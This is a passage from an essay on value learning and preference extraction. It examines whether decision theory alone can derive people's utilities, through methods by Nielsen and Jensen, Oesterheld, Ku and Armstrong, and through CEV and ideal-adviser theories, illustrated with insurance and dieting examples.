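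or when *q* is more than 20%. If all of her patients are either almost certainly sick or almost certainly healthy, she will make the same decisions as a doctor who considers the two mistakes equally bad. An observer can tell the two doctors apart only by watching them decide uncertain cases. The paper proves that uncertainty makes preferences easier to identify, and that observers can sometimes identify them exactly even when the decision maker is not optimal.

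That last result must restrict how people can fall short, or it would contradict Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. A doctor who treats every patient whose chance of being sick is more than 20% may instead consider treating a healthy patient as bad as leaving a sick one untreated, but overestimate the risk, as the homeowner may.

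## Procedures that try to carry out the extraction

The commenter who proposed the derivation thesis wanted a formal, automatic way to get from a person to a decision problem. Several researchers have described procedures that attempt something like this, some of them years before the comment. Each procedure starts from facts about a person or a physical system and ends with a utility function, so we can check which of its steps come from decision theory.

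### Inequalities from observed choices

In *Learning a decision maker's utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, Nielsen and Jensen (2004) work with influence diagrams. An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem that shows a person's choices, the uncertain events that matter to them, and the resulting gains and losses. Calculating the best choices requires probabilities for the events and utilities for the outcomes. Computer scientists already had several methods for learning the probabilities from data but had largely neglected learning the utilities. Nielsen and Jensen look for a utility function that, together with the rest of the diagram, explains the person's past behavior.

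Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005) describe a related method in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* that uses each choice a person makes as evidence about her utility function. If she is rational, the option she took has at least as high an expected utility as any option she passed up. Each choice therefore gives the observer an inequality, which rules out some utility functions.

Suppose the observer knows that the homeowner puts the risk of fire at 1 in 2,000, and knows all of her utilities except that of an uninsured loss, *L*. When she buys the policy for $100, he learns that

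0.0005 × 900 + 0.9995 × 999 ≥ 0.0005 × L + 0.9995 × 1,000

so *L* is at most −1,099. The next year the premium rises to $200, which lowers the two insured utilities to 899 and 998, and she goes without. The same calculation now shows that *L* is at least −3,099. Her choices at premiums between $100 and $200 would narrow the range further.

Everything in this calculation comes from decision theory except the facts about her. But those facts have to include her beliefs, and Hansen and colleagues assume that the observer already knows the agent's probabilities. If he didn't, he could again mistake an overestimate of the risk for a dread of fire.

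An observer also rarely sees what a person would do in every situation. An earlier version of the method loosened the inequalities so that they could not exclude the person's true utilities. Hansen and colleagues instead guessed the missing choices from the ones they had seen. In their experiments, this was more accurate and needed fewer observations.

The calculation fails when people are inconsistent. Suppose the homeowner refuses the policy at $50 in the third year. That would make *L* at least −99, and no number is both at least −99 and at most −1,099. If the observer lets her other utilities vary too, he can always satisfy the inequalities by giving every outcome the same number. Every option is then equally good, and the function explains none of her choices. Nielsen and Jensen warn that methods which assume consistent behaviour may find only a trivial function like this.

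They treat inconsistent behaviour as random deviation from a true utility function, and propose two algorithms for learning that function. One learns from a batch of observations, and the other adapts as observations come in, which suits people whose preferences change. In their tests, both algorithms approached the true utility function even with very few observations. But such a test requires the experimenter to know the decision maker's true utility function already, and nobody has independent knowledge of the homeowner's.

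The assumption that errors are random does not come from decision theory, and it fails when a bias always shifts choices in the same direction, as temptation does. The participants in the experiment by Evans and colleagues allowed for such biases when explaining an agent's choices. Even a real inconsistency may not be an error. If the refusal at $50 shows that the homeowner has changed her mind about fire, the observer should discard the inequalities from earlier years. If she was distracted that day, he should discard the new one. In either case she could be maximising expected utility nearly all the time, so decision theory does not determine which inequalities he should discard.

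### Bayes' rule applied to a physical object

Unlike an influence diagram, the formalization in Oesterheld's *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) does not start with a specification of who is deciding and what the options are. Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. Oesterheld objects that earlier formal versions treat the agents and their utility functions as given, although in the real world physical processes produce both.

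He works with cellular automata, simple model worlds made of cells that change their values according to a fixed rule. An object in such a world is just a pattern of cell values, which he calls a structure. To find out whether a structure *s*, existing at a particular time, has the utility function *u*, he uses Bayes' rule:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise *u* would have chosen to put the structure *s* there. P(u) is how plausible the goal *u* is before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests setting P(u) with a standard formal version of Occam's razor, which gives simpler goals higher starting probabilities.

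For example, suppose that a small space could contain any of 16 structures, and that an observer who finds *s* there considers three goals:

| Candidate goal | P(u) | P(s given u) | Product | P(u given s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A demanding goal that *s* serves far better than the rest | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 51% |
| An easy goal that *s* and seven others serve equally well | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 35% |
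| Indifference to everything | 0.4 | 0.0625 | 0.025 | 14% |

Although the demanding goal was the least plausible at first, it ends up the most probable because few structures would have served it. Oesterheld's example of an easy goal is increasing entropy, roughly the disorder of a system. Entropy increases almost everywhere, so its increase around an organism is weak evidence of what the organism wants.

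The formula also handles the Texas Sharpshooter function well. Suppose there are 2ⁿ possible structures, so specifying one takes *n* bits. A goal that rewards the existence of exactly one structure makes that structure certain, but the goal's own probability is only about 2⁻ⁿ, because describing the goal requires describing the structure. Indifference is a very simple goal, but it gives the structure a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. The product of the two probabilities is about the same for both goals, so the formula doesn't favor the contrived one. In general, a goal that takes *k* bits to describe scores higher than indifference only if it makes the structure more than 2ᵏ times as likely as indifference does.

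Oesterheld does not go on to select the most probable goal. He defines the welfare of a structure in a history *h* of the world as an average over all possible utility functions:

U(s) = Σ P(u | s) × u(h)

This avoids having to choose between two goals that explain a person's actions almost equally well, since both count. But it makes the scale of each utility function matter. As Oesterheld notes, *u* and 2*u* represent the same preferences, but 2*u* counts for twice as much in a sum. He sets this problem aside when adding up the welfare of different individuals, but it arises even for a single individual with several candidate goals.

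Oesterheld writes that specifying the probability P(s | u) exactly seems to require a solution to the problem of normative decision theory, and he mentions the dispute between causal and evidential theorists as a sign of how hard that is. On his account, then, someone has to find the correct theory of choice before extraction can begin, which is roughly what a supporter of the derivation thesis would expect.

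But a theory of perfectly rational choice would not be enough, because the agent who chooses the structure is only approximately rational. A perfect designer who wanted the dieter to be slim would not have given him a weakness for cake. The weakness is evidence against slimness as his goal, but its strength depends on how error-prone we assume the designer is, and on whether we expect such designers to make this kind of mistake. So P(s | u) includes assumptions about error that Mindermann and Armstrong would place in the planner. Oesterheld also says that the prior probabilities of goals and structures are ultimately subjective, although he thinks there are natural choices for them.

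A physical world contains nothing except the structure itself, so Oesterheld has to define what it means for the structure to have a goal. He also assumes that this goal is the purpose of an imaginary agent who selected the structure. This may be reasonable for a thermostat. But a human body is extremely well suited to having children, and an agent who wanted as many descendants as possible might well have selected it. The formula could therefore give some weight to that goal even in people who have never wanted a family.

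Nobody can check how much weight that is, because the sums run over all possible structures and utility functions, and the version of Occam's razor that Oesterheld suggests, Solomonoff's, is incomputable. Applying the formula to the real world would also require complete information about every particle. Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and describes the work as a first step that may need to be revised or abandoned.

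### Attributing a decision algorithm to a brain

June Ku, who has a background in academic philosophy and programming, proposes a procedure called MetaEthical.AI that looks for preferences in the brain. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. Ku introduces the proposal in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* and says there that these assumptions are meant to turn a philosophical problem into an engineering problem.

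The first stage attributes a decision algorithm to each brain. The algorithm describes the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences, while the causal model describes it only in terms of physical states. Ku connects the two descriptions with a function that translates brain states into states of the algorithm. For any brain state, letting the brain run and then translating the result must lead to the same decision as translating the state first and then running the algorithm.

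For the homeowner, a translation might map one pattern of neural activity to "believes the risk is 1 in 2,000 and dreads a fire". The algorithm calculates that someone in this state buys the policy. When the brain runs, it moves her hand across the form, and the translation maps this movement to "buys the policy". The two results match, so the translation passes here, but it must also pass for every other state her brain could be in and every input it could receive.

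More than one algorithm may pass, so Ku needs a way to choose among them. Ku's 2019 outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, gives several criteria. The best algorithm provides a short description of how the brain's states cause one another, and it explains as much of the brain as possible. Its beliefs obey the laws of probability. It is also instrumentally rational, meaning it chooses suitable means to its ends, with respect to both its ordinary utility function and its higher-order utility functions, which concern what to value and how to decide.

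Ku draws on two philosophers, combining David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation with Daniel Dennett's idea of interpreting a system as a rational agent. The result resembles what Lewis wanted to do with Karl but is far more explicit. Like Lewis's view, it rules out the indifferent, anti-greedy and reversed accounts of the dieter. It also counts against the greedy account, which would have to list everything the dieter does and so does little to shorten the description of his brain.

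The remaining accounts are that he has a weak will and that he cares about appearances. He is perfectly rational on the second account, but the first may describe his brain better, for example if the sight of cake activates a process that interrupts his plans. Suppose that the first account shortens the description of his brain by 60% and makes him instrumentally rational in 90% of his decisions, while the second shortens it by 50% and makes him rational in all of them. Deciding which algorithm "best satisfies" the criteria then requires a rule for weighing brevity against rationality, which decision theory does not provide.

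The second stage corrects the preferences found in the first. Ku wants the utility function that the person's decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions by its own higher-order standards. Because brains are messy, the final version of the proposal simulates every way the person might continue to develop and then combines the utility functions of these possible successors. A successor gets more weight if it is likely, if its changes of mind satisfied the original person's standards, and if it has not become a different person through unrelated "distortions" of value.

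A reader asked how anyone could recognise a distortion, since one person's bias may be another's taste. The reader also thought that much of what makes a person unique comes from such distortions. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards, such as a change due to noise or mere association. This definition doesn't require a standard that all agents share, and Ku doubts that many such standards exist.

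Ku's answer keeps the analyst's opinions out of the second stage but makes that stage depend heavily on the first. When the dieter thinks "I shouldn't have eaten that", he may be applying his own standard or repeating what his mother used to tell him. If the first stage wrongly counts his mother's rule as his own, the second stage will favour successors who have learned to live by it.

Another reader pointed out that Ku's rule for combining utility functions ranked only outcomes, which is not enough for comparing gambles. Von Neumann's method would have filled this gap. Ku agreed that the functions would have to rank gambles too.

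Unlike Oesterheld, Ku has written the procedure as a program. In the discussion of the introduction, Ku estimated that about 42% of its parts had automated tests, mostly the easier parts, and expected the rest to contain some minor bugs. The only part Ku knew to be uncomputable was the measure of simplicity, and an approximation could replace it. No real computer could run the program on a brain, and Ku doesn't expect one to. The program is meant to define what a practical method should try to approximate.

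### Starting from partial preferences

Armstrong set out a different approach in a 2019 research agenda. He and Mindermann had already proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want. In the agenda, he accepted that extracting preferences requires normative assumptions and tried to choose good ones.

His starting point is what he calls partial preferences. These occur in a person's own mental models, and each compares two situations that differ in a single respect. Wishing to be rich rather than poor is one example, and not wanting to walk down a dark alley for fear of a mugging is another. The procedure has roughly four steps:

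1. Identify the person's partial preferences and how strong each one is. Since nobody has many of them in mind at once, bring out others with brief hypothetical questions that disturb the person's thinking as little as possible.
2. Work out what the mental symbols in them, such as "rich", refer to in the world.
3. Extend each group of similar preferences to situations the person has never considered, and put them all on a common scale.
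4. Add them up. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of the others.

The result is a utility function, a form Armstrong chooses for a practical reason. He thinks utility functions are more stable than other kinds of preferences in an agent that can modify itself. Decision theory does not determine which mental states to include or how to weigh them. He acknowledges that identifying partial preferences with what people want is a choice that nothing in the world forces anyone to make.

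The choices can affect the advice. Suppose that the homeowner's wish for security counts 6 in favour of renewing her policy and her wish to save money counts 4 against it. She also wishes that she cared less about possessions. If that wish halves the weight of security to 3, the adviser should let the policy lapse, but if it reduces the weight by only a quarter, to 4.5, he should still renew.

Armstrong recognises that there are many such choices and hopes they will not matter much, provided every version of the result avoids disasters. A strong preference against killing everyone, for example, should stop the total from favouring any outcome that involves it. He aims for a function that is adequate rather than elegant, and warns that pursuing elegance could be dangerous if it sacrificed some of what people really care about. This is the main objection to his agenda for someone drawn to the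 derivation thesis by the prospect of a single correct answer, but Armstrong sees it as a reason not to want the answer to come from a neat theory.

One reader doubted that the third step was possible. He valued positive conscious experiences, but did not know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and did not see how machine learning could find out for him. Armstrong agreed that current techniques could not do this, and said the difficulty belonged to the step of working out what mental symbols refer to. That moves the problem to an earlier step without making it easier. A person's concept of conscious experience may not determine which unfamiliar systems it covers.

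### Does looking inside the skull help?

In the discussion of Muehlhauser's post, one reader thought people should instead ask which algorithms are actually running in a person's head, since any function that fits the person's actions can predict them. Ku's procedure is an attempt to find those algorithms.

The theorem about planners and rewards does not rule this out, because it concerns only what can be learned from a policy. The weak-will and appearances accounts of the dieter predict the same actions but suggest different causes. If he talks about his diet to impress people, the process that produces the talk should use some representation of what people will think of him. A good enough model of his brain would show whether it does, which no amount of behaviour could.

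A procedure may still fail to use such evidence. Oesterheld's formula takes the whole physical structure as its input, but a rational agent who selects a structure for its effects on the world has no reason to prefer one of two brains that would act in exactly the same way. The formula will therefore treat the two brains alike, unless a goal concerns the brain itself or one brain takes more resources to run.

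Even a procedure that does use the evidence needs a definition of what to extract. A reader of Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) asked whether a complete and perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would say no unless one also had a function that took a snapshot of the model and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. In his 2019 agenda, Armstrong says that his definition of partial preferences escapes the theorem because it refers to processes inside the brain, but that it is still a normative assumption.

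The number of such assumptions needed is partly an empirical question, and Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In both, people give a machine a few labelled examples. They might tell it that people are biased when a number they have just seen influences what they are willing to pay (anchoring). In the optimistic scenario, the machine generalises correctly from these examples and can then learn what people want from novels and psychology papers, which it could previously treat only as more human behaviour to predict.

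In the pessimistic scenario, the categories are harder to separate. Armstrong argues that anchoring has almost the same form as an ordinary taste, and that it resembles a preference more than it resembles some other biases, such as hindsight bias. The brain also reuses its parts, so that moral concern about purity, for instance, draws on the same machinery as disgust. A machine that learned the categories from a few examples might misclassify unfamiliar cases, and greater intelligence would not correct this if there were no natural boundary to find. People interpret one another using a built-in understanding of other minds, but to copy that understanding, the machine would have to separate it from everything else in the brain, which is the same kind of problem.

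Another reader suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. The same preferences lie behind both, but many biases affect them differently. For example, people are more impatient in what they do than in what they say they want. Any difference between the two is therefore likely to be bias. The reader thought this method would need fewer assumptions but not eliminate them, which seems right. It still assumes, for instance, that a person's preferences stay the same when he goes from acting to judging. Joe, who regretted the cake only in front of the mirror, may be a counterexample.

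Armstrong gives his deeper reason for doubting that the brain settles the matter in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He argues that "this person has these preferences" expresses a stance, a way of interpreting the person for some purpose, rather than a fact about the person. Dennett had described treating a system as a rational agent in order to predict it. Armstrong's stance is instead meant to find out what someone wants in order to provide it, and the best interpretation for one purpose need not be the best for the other. He thinks that evolution gave people an instinct for interpreting each other, so their shared interpretation feels like a plain fact. The same instinct once led people to explain lightning by Thor's anger, which they found easy to understand even though an angry god is far more complicated than electromagnetism.

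A reader with the username Veedrac replied that he preferred a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denied this would be factually wrong. He compared preferences to temperature, which is not subjective even though the maker of a thermometer can choose whether larger numbers mean hotter or colder. In the same way, he argued, if many reward functions fit a person, this shows only that the numbers are arbitrary. Armstrong still denied that an outside observer without human empathy would attribute any specific preferences to people, and said it was enough that people could use their own empathy and self-reflection to define them.

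The comparison with temperature works well for Veedrac's own example. Heat flows from hotter things to colder ones whatever scale we use, so there is a direction that does not depend on convention. Agony and happiness plausibly have a similar direction, since people in agony struggle to make it stop. It is harder to find one for the dieter, who likes both eating cake and being slim. Two observers could agree on every fact about how much he enjoys each, and about the brain processes that produce the enjoyment, and still disagree about which one to help him with.

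Ku holds that a physical state is a preference when it plays the right role in the brain, and that it is then as real as anything else. Ku rejects the idea that preferences exist only in an observer's interpretation. One reader of Armstrong's agenda took the opposite position, arguing that once someone has chosen a way of modelling people, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the model against, and the best one can do is to model people as they want to be modelled.

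The derivation thesis assumes that there is a correct answer to find, so it needs something closer to Ku's view. But it also needs decision theory to specify the right role. In decision theory, preferences combine with beliefs to produce choices. In the animal that kept pressing the lever for poisoned cheese, both the stored value of pressing and the planning system's value could fill that role. A complete map of its brain would show both, and an observer would need the animal's history to know that the stored value was out of date. No similar history shows whether the dieter's liking for cake is out of date.

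The four main proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Data | Role of decision theory | Added assumptions | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Jensen | Observed choices and a model of the decision problem | Choices reveal which options have the highest expected utility | Inconsistencies are random deviations from a true utility function | Two algorithms that the researchers have tested |
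| Oesterheld | The complete physical state of a model world | Determines how likely a rational agent would be to select a structure | Simple goals are more probable; a structure's goal is the purpose of an imaginary agent who selected it | Mathematical definition, incomputable |
| Ku | A complete causal model of the world and the brains in it | Supplies the form of the algorithm and the standards of coherence and rationality | A balance between brevity, rationality and coverage; a way of weighting possible successors | Program for an infinitely powerful computer, with tests for about 42% of its parts |
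| Armstrong's agenda | Mental models and answers to brief hypothetical questions | Supplies the form of the result | Partial preferences count as what people want; rules for extending and weighting them | Research plan with many steps still to be made exact |

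## Whether anything is left to extrapolate

Suppose one of these procedures works and gives the homeowner's adviser a decision problem that correctly separates her beliefs, utilities and mistakes. Her preferences could still seem a poor guide to what he should do for her, because she may have false beliefs or too little information, may never have thought about some of the options, or may wish she wanted different things. If the derivation thesis is right, the adviser can deal with all of this without changing her utilities.

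### False beliefs and missing information

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the liquid in front of him is gin, when it is really petrol. A friend who takes the glass away seems to be acting on what the man would want if he knew more, which sounds like extrapolation. But the man's present decision problem already contains everything the friend needs. Suppose that drinking gin is worth 10 to him, drinking petrol −100, and drinking nothing 0. He is 99% sure that it is gin, so by his own lights drinking is worth

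0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9

The friend has smelled the bottle and knows it contains petrol. She does the calculation with her own probabilities and his utilities, and gets −100.

A long comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post by Muehlhauser and crazy88, describes an AI performing the same operation when it sees someone about to drink bleach that he believes is water. An accurate model of the person predicts that he will drink the bleach. If the model separates his ultimate values from his beliefs, the AI can replace those beliefs with its own, rerun the model, and conclude that it should give him water. The comment calls this kind of manipulation the basic paradigm of CEV. So some of what CEV's supporters count as extrapolation requires only successful extraction and ordinary decision theory.

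Extrapolation corrects only what the extraction has classified as a belief. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. Correcting her beliefs changes which option is best for her if she wants to marry him because she expects to be happy with him, but not if she wants to marry him however it turns out.

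Often nobody has the missing facts yet. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, although a fully informed version of her wouldn't want to, because that version would already know. Under expected utility theory she still has a reason to look it up, because the value of information depends on what she could do with it, given what she knows now.

For example, suppose the homeowner thinks there is a 10% chance that her wiring is faulty. If it is, the risk of a fire is 1 in 200, and otherwise it is 1 in 2,000, so the overall risk is 0.00095. With the utilities in the original table, insurance is worth buying only if the risk is above about 0.0011. She therefore goes without, and her expected utility is 999.05. An electrician could tell her which risk she faces. If the wiring was faulty, she would buy the policy, which would be worth about 998.5 to her, and if it was sound,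 she would go without, which would be worth 999.5. Her expected utility with the inspection is

0.1 × 998.5 + 0.9 × 999.5 = 999.4

The inspection is worth about 0.35 to her, or about $35, since $100 is worth 1 on her scale. Her adviser can recommend it at any lower price without asking what a better-informed homeowner would want. (He does have to assume expected utility theory, since Buchak's theory sometimes favours refusing free information.)

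This calculation works because the homeowner understands what she might learn. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes a harder case. Fred is a hunter-gatherer from an imaginary island where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and a helper wants to know what program he would like an AI to run. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to face moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and different possible versions of him would write different programs. His present wishes do rule out some answers. He would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what either of those is. The helper can work that out by combining his wishes with her own knowledge, but she can't derive from his present probabilities the views he would form about questions he has never considered.

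### Unfamiliar outcomes

Some gaps in a person's preferences are gaps in her knowledge. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no preference about it, but she may well prefer food she enjoys. If a fruit she loves is worth 10 to her, a fruit she dislikes is worth −2, and she thinks she is equally likely to love or dislike pineapple, then trying it has an expected value of 4.

Other choices would change the standards she judges by. Rosati (1995) discusses someone who is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Each life would cultivate some of her sensibilities and stifle others. Suppose that she would come to value them like this:

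| | After living sympathetically | After living obtusely |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the sympathetic life | 8 | 2 |
| Value of the obtuse life | 1 | 7 |

Whichever life she chose, she would be glad she had chosen it. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that a person's feelings about a life while she is leading it determine how good it is for her. On that view, we should compare the 8 with the 7. But von Neumann's method doesn't fix the unit or zero point of each scale, so her choices don't establish that an 8 from one point of view is larger than a 7 from the other. Relying on people's attitudes toward the lives they are leading also has unwelcome results. As another comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out, a heroin addict may strongly approve of taking heroin, but few people think this is a reason to start someone on it.

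Decision theory has little to add. The axiom of completeness requires her to rank the two lives, but an observer who supplied a ranking would be making it up, much as SuperReasoner would with cake and fruit. He could instead report that she has no ranking. A reader of *Against utilitarianism*, gwern's summary of the debate over such comparisons, thought this acceptable. A definition of baldness should not sort every head into bald or not bald, and an account of what is good for a person may likewise leave two lives incomparable. If the adviser accepts this, he can let her take either life. The derivation thesis then survives, provided a correct extraction may have gaps. But if he fills the gap by asking what she would prefer after trying both lives, he is extrapolating, and he has to decide how the imagined trial should go.

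### Unwanted desires

People also have desires they would rather not have. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, give the example of Mary, who wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't want to. They use such cases to argue that we should look for the values people would have if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have.

Mary's wish is one of her present preferences, though, and a utility function can include it if the outcomes describe what she desires as well as what she eats. At least two rankings fit her wish:

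| | Desire is a nuisance | Desire should not count |
|---|---|---|
| No desire, no cake | 10 | 10 |
| Desire, cake | 6 | 3 |
| Desire, no cake | 3 | 6 |

On both rankings, an adviser should help her lose the desire if he can. While she still has it, he should give her cake if she finds the desire a nuisance and keep cake away if she thinks the desire should not count. Working out which ranking is hers is difficult, but it is still a problem of extraction.

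A similar analysis covers part of Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who decides to kill a man called Steve, saying it is because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. An adviser could correct Fred's false belief about his motive and appeal to a moral view he already holds. But *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* also appeals to how Fred would develop. His wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years, and a Fred who hated less would be horrified at his earlier decision. That prediction may be correct, but decision theory alone can't show that the later Fred should have a say.

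Taken alone, a person's present utilities count against giving her later self a say. Suppose that a year of reflection would lead the homeowner to care much less about possessions. Let u be her present utility function and v her later one, and let a and b be the options that u and v recommend, given the same beliefs. Since a is the best option by u,

EU by u of a ≥ EU by u of b

If reflection changes only her utilities, it can't lead her to a better choice by her present standard, and it may lead her to a worse one. If she puts the risk of fire at 1 in 500 and would let the policy lapse after reflection, the change would lower her expected utility by about 0.8, measured by her present utilities. By that measure, she will tend to find it attractive to learn new facts but not to acquire new ends.

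The result is different if she already wants to act on the judgment she would reach. Her present utility function then refers to that judgment, much as Nesov's definitions pick out a number whose value the agent does not know, and a year of thought is worthwhile for the same reason as the electrician's visit. But her wish has to specify which changes would count as reaching a judgment. *On the limits of idealized values* lists many candidates, including full information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, the removal of biases, greater empathy or intelligence, and the outcome of a long negotiation between different points of view. An extraction can find the homeowner's view about which of these to trust if she has one, but decision theory cannot supply that view if she doesn't.

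One LessWrong participant suggested learning a person's values in two stages. The first would learn only how she wants to live while she works out her values, perhaps somewhere safe where she can think and talk to others. The second would learn her full utility function from the lives she had chosen. Another participant replied that this assumes people can be mistaken about everything except how they want their lives to go. The proposer agreed that this was a stretch, since he was almost certainly mistaken about that too. For instance, he wanted to be free from manipulation only because he did not know how to safely let an AI argue with him about his values.

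*Against utilitarianism* quotes an argument by the philosopher David Enoch which suggests that we may not need the further step. Keeping a watch's batteries charged makes sense because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong and charging the batteries would be pointless. Similarly, if a person's preferences determine which outcomes are good for her, it is unclear what we would get right by improving them.

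The argument doesn't affect the petrol case, because the man's belief about the bottle is supposed to match a fact that doesn't depend on the belief, and his own wish for gin explains why he would want it corrected. The argument is a bigger problem for someone who wants to revise his utilities. Loeb (1995) identifies two intuitions behind accounts that appeal to informed preferences. The first is that a person's good is tied to what motivates her, and the second is that informed motivations are better than uninformed ones. Decision theory explains why both could be true when the information serves ends she already has, but if the information would give her new ends, someone has to explain in what sense those ends are better.

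### Coherent extrapolated volition

CEV combines several of these corrections. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* distinguishes a person's decision from his volition. If Fred chooses box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is for box B. Yudkowsky calls the procedure that derives Fred's volition from his brain and the facts a "dynamic", and describes the one he wants in four main clauses. Decision theory covers some of these clauses much better than others.

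| Clause | Example | What decision theory supplies | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Fred would ask for the box with the diamond | New probabilities with the same utilities | Concepts that Fred lacks |
| Thought faster | Another week of thought would reveal a simpler way to get a banana | A better search for means to the same ends | A rule for cases where thinking changes the ends |
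| Were more the people we wished we were | Fred would repudiate killing Steve | Weight for the wishes he already has about his desires | A model of how he would develop and a reason to trust it |
| Had grown up farther together | People would develop among others, and not alone in a padded cell | Ways to predict how people would respond to each other | A choice of which influences to include |

Yudkowsky adds that the procedure should extrapolate people in the way they want to be extrapolated. It would check whether Fred wants a certain desire to be part of his volition before working out what that volition favours. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, lists better self-control among the conditions for extrapolation. That condition presupposes an account of error, because better self-control would make the dieter eat less cake only if eating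 it was a failure of control.

Yudkowsky also names three ways a volition can be a poor guide. "Spread" means it is unpredictable. "Muddle" means it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. The original proposal was to listen to distant selves mainly when they object. For example, an 80% chance that our very remote future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand may not be a reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have.

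Even if CEV can itself count as a method of extraction, as the commenter who proposed the derivation thesis suggested, the dispute is substantive, because the two sides can start with the same brain and end with different utility functions. Suppose psychologists discovered that people who reflect for a year usually become more afraid of fire. CEV would then give more weight to insuring the homeowner's house. A derivation from her present utilities would not, unless she wanted to defer to her later self. CEV can justify the change with a model of human reflection, but the derivation thesis requires a justification from decision theory.

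In Yudkowsky's proposal, someone has to write a first version of the procedure, which can then be used to work out what version people would prefer, so he does not claim that reflection can justify itself from nothing. He says that different satisfactory starting points might all lead to much the same result, or might each lead to a different procedure that meets its own standards. If they converge, it matters little who writes the first version, but otherwise that person's choice affects what everyone gets, and two competent programmers could reach different answers about the same homeowner.

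Muehlhauser and Helm hope that extrapolation will also make people's values simpler and more consistent, since people who notice a contradiction in their preferences sometimes resolve it. Extrapolation would then do part of what the derivation thesis assigns to extraction. But their open questions include which extrapolation algorithm to use and how to extract from the brain a coherent set of values that leads to a unique result.

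### Ideal advisers and their critics

Moral philosophers have debated an idea similar to CEV for much longer. They noticed that what a fully informed person wants for herself may not suit someone less informed, as the film example shows. Several therefore proposed that what is good for a person is what an ideal version of her, fully informed and perfectly rational, would advise her actual self to pursue. Rosati calls these "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

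Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. One problem is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many ideal advisers, who may disagree. Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a parliament in which versions of the person from different times and lines of development vote and bargain with each other. Suppose that the parliament instead simply added up utilities:

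| | Earlier self | Later self | Total | Total with later self's scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live in the country | 10 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Live in the city | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Doubling the scale of one self's utilities changes the decision, even though the new scale represents that self's choices just as accurately. Voting and bargaining avoid adding utilities but need rules of their own. One reader asked why a parliament should be acceptable within a person when people don't accept one as the final way to settle disagreements with each other. The derivation thesis can avoid the problem when an adviser makes a single decision now, because he can use the homeowner's present utilities. The problem returns if he has to manage her affairs for thirty years and her preferences change.

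Sobel also supposes that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can spoil a person's judgment of another. The adviser would then have to live each life, forget it, live the next, and finally remember them all. But remembering a sympathetic life as someone who has also been obtuse may be quite unlike living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. The derivation thesis doesn't use an adviser, but it has the same difficulty with unfamiliar lives, because an extraction that ranks every possible life needs some basis for comparing lives the person can't appreciate together. Some of Sobel's critics answer that ordinary judgments are rough too, and that an account of what is good for people need not be perfect.

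Muehlhauser and crazy88 defend CEV in a similar way. A theory of what it *is* for something to be good for a person has to cover every case, whereas CEV only has to help an AI estimate what is good for her. This defense works less well for the commenter, who wanted the *correct* way of extracting preferences. An estimate can be useful without being uniquely correct, but it still matters what is being estimated.

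Sobel's last objection is that an adviser used to perfection might find the actual person's life so limited that she would be better off dead. The commenter who gave the heroin example suggests that the adviser would think this because of judging outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, as people do in prospect theory. Under a consistent utility function over the person's experiences, her ordinary life would not count as a terrible loss just because the adviser's life was better, which is an advantage of using decision theory. But converting the person's gains and losses into a single ranking of outcomes is the kind of correction that Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend, and it needs the same justification.

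Rosati's objections divide the two views more clearly. She argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of someone who hurts her friends by pointing out their failings. An adviser who understood the friends' discomfort would need empathy that she may lack, and she might then care no more about its advice than a person who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-loving version of himself would order. Extracting only the tactless woman's present preferences guarantees the connection to what she cares about. That is the best reason these debates give for stopping at present preferences, though the result would leave her as tactless as before unless she wishes to change. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that personal ideals can count among a person's present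 motivations. If so, a defender of informed preferences can keep the connection too, and so can a defender of the derivation thesis, by treating the ideals in the same way as Mary's wish.

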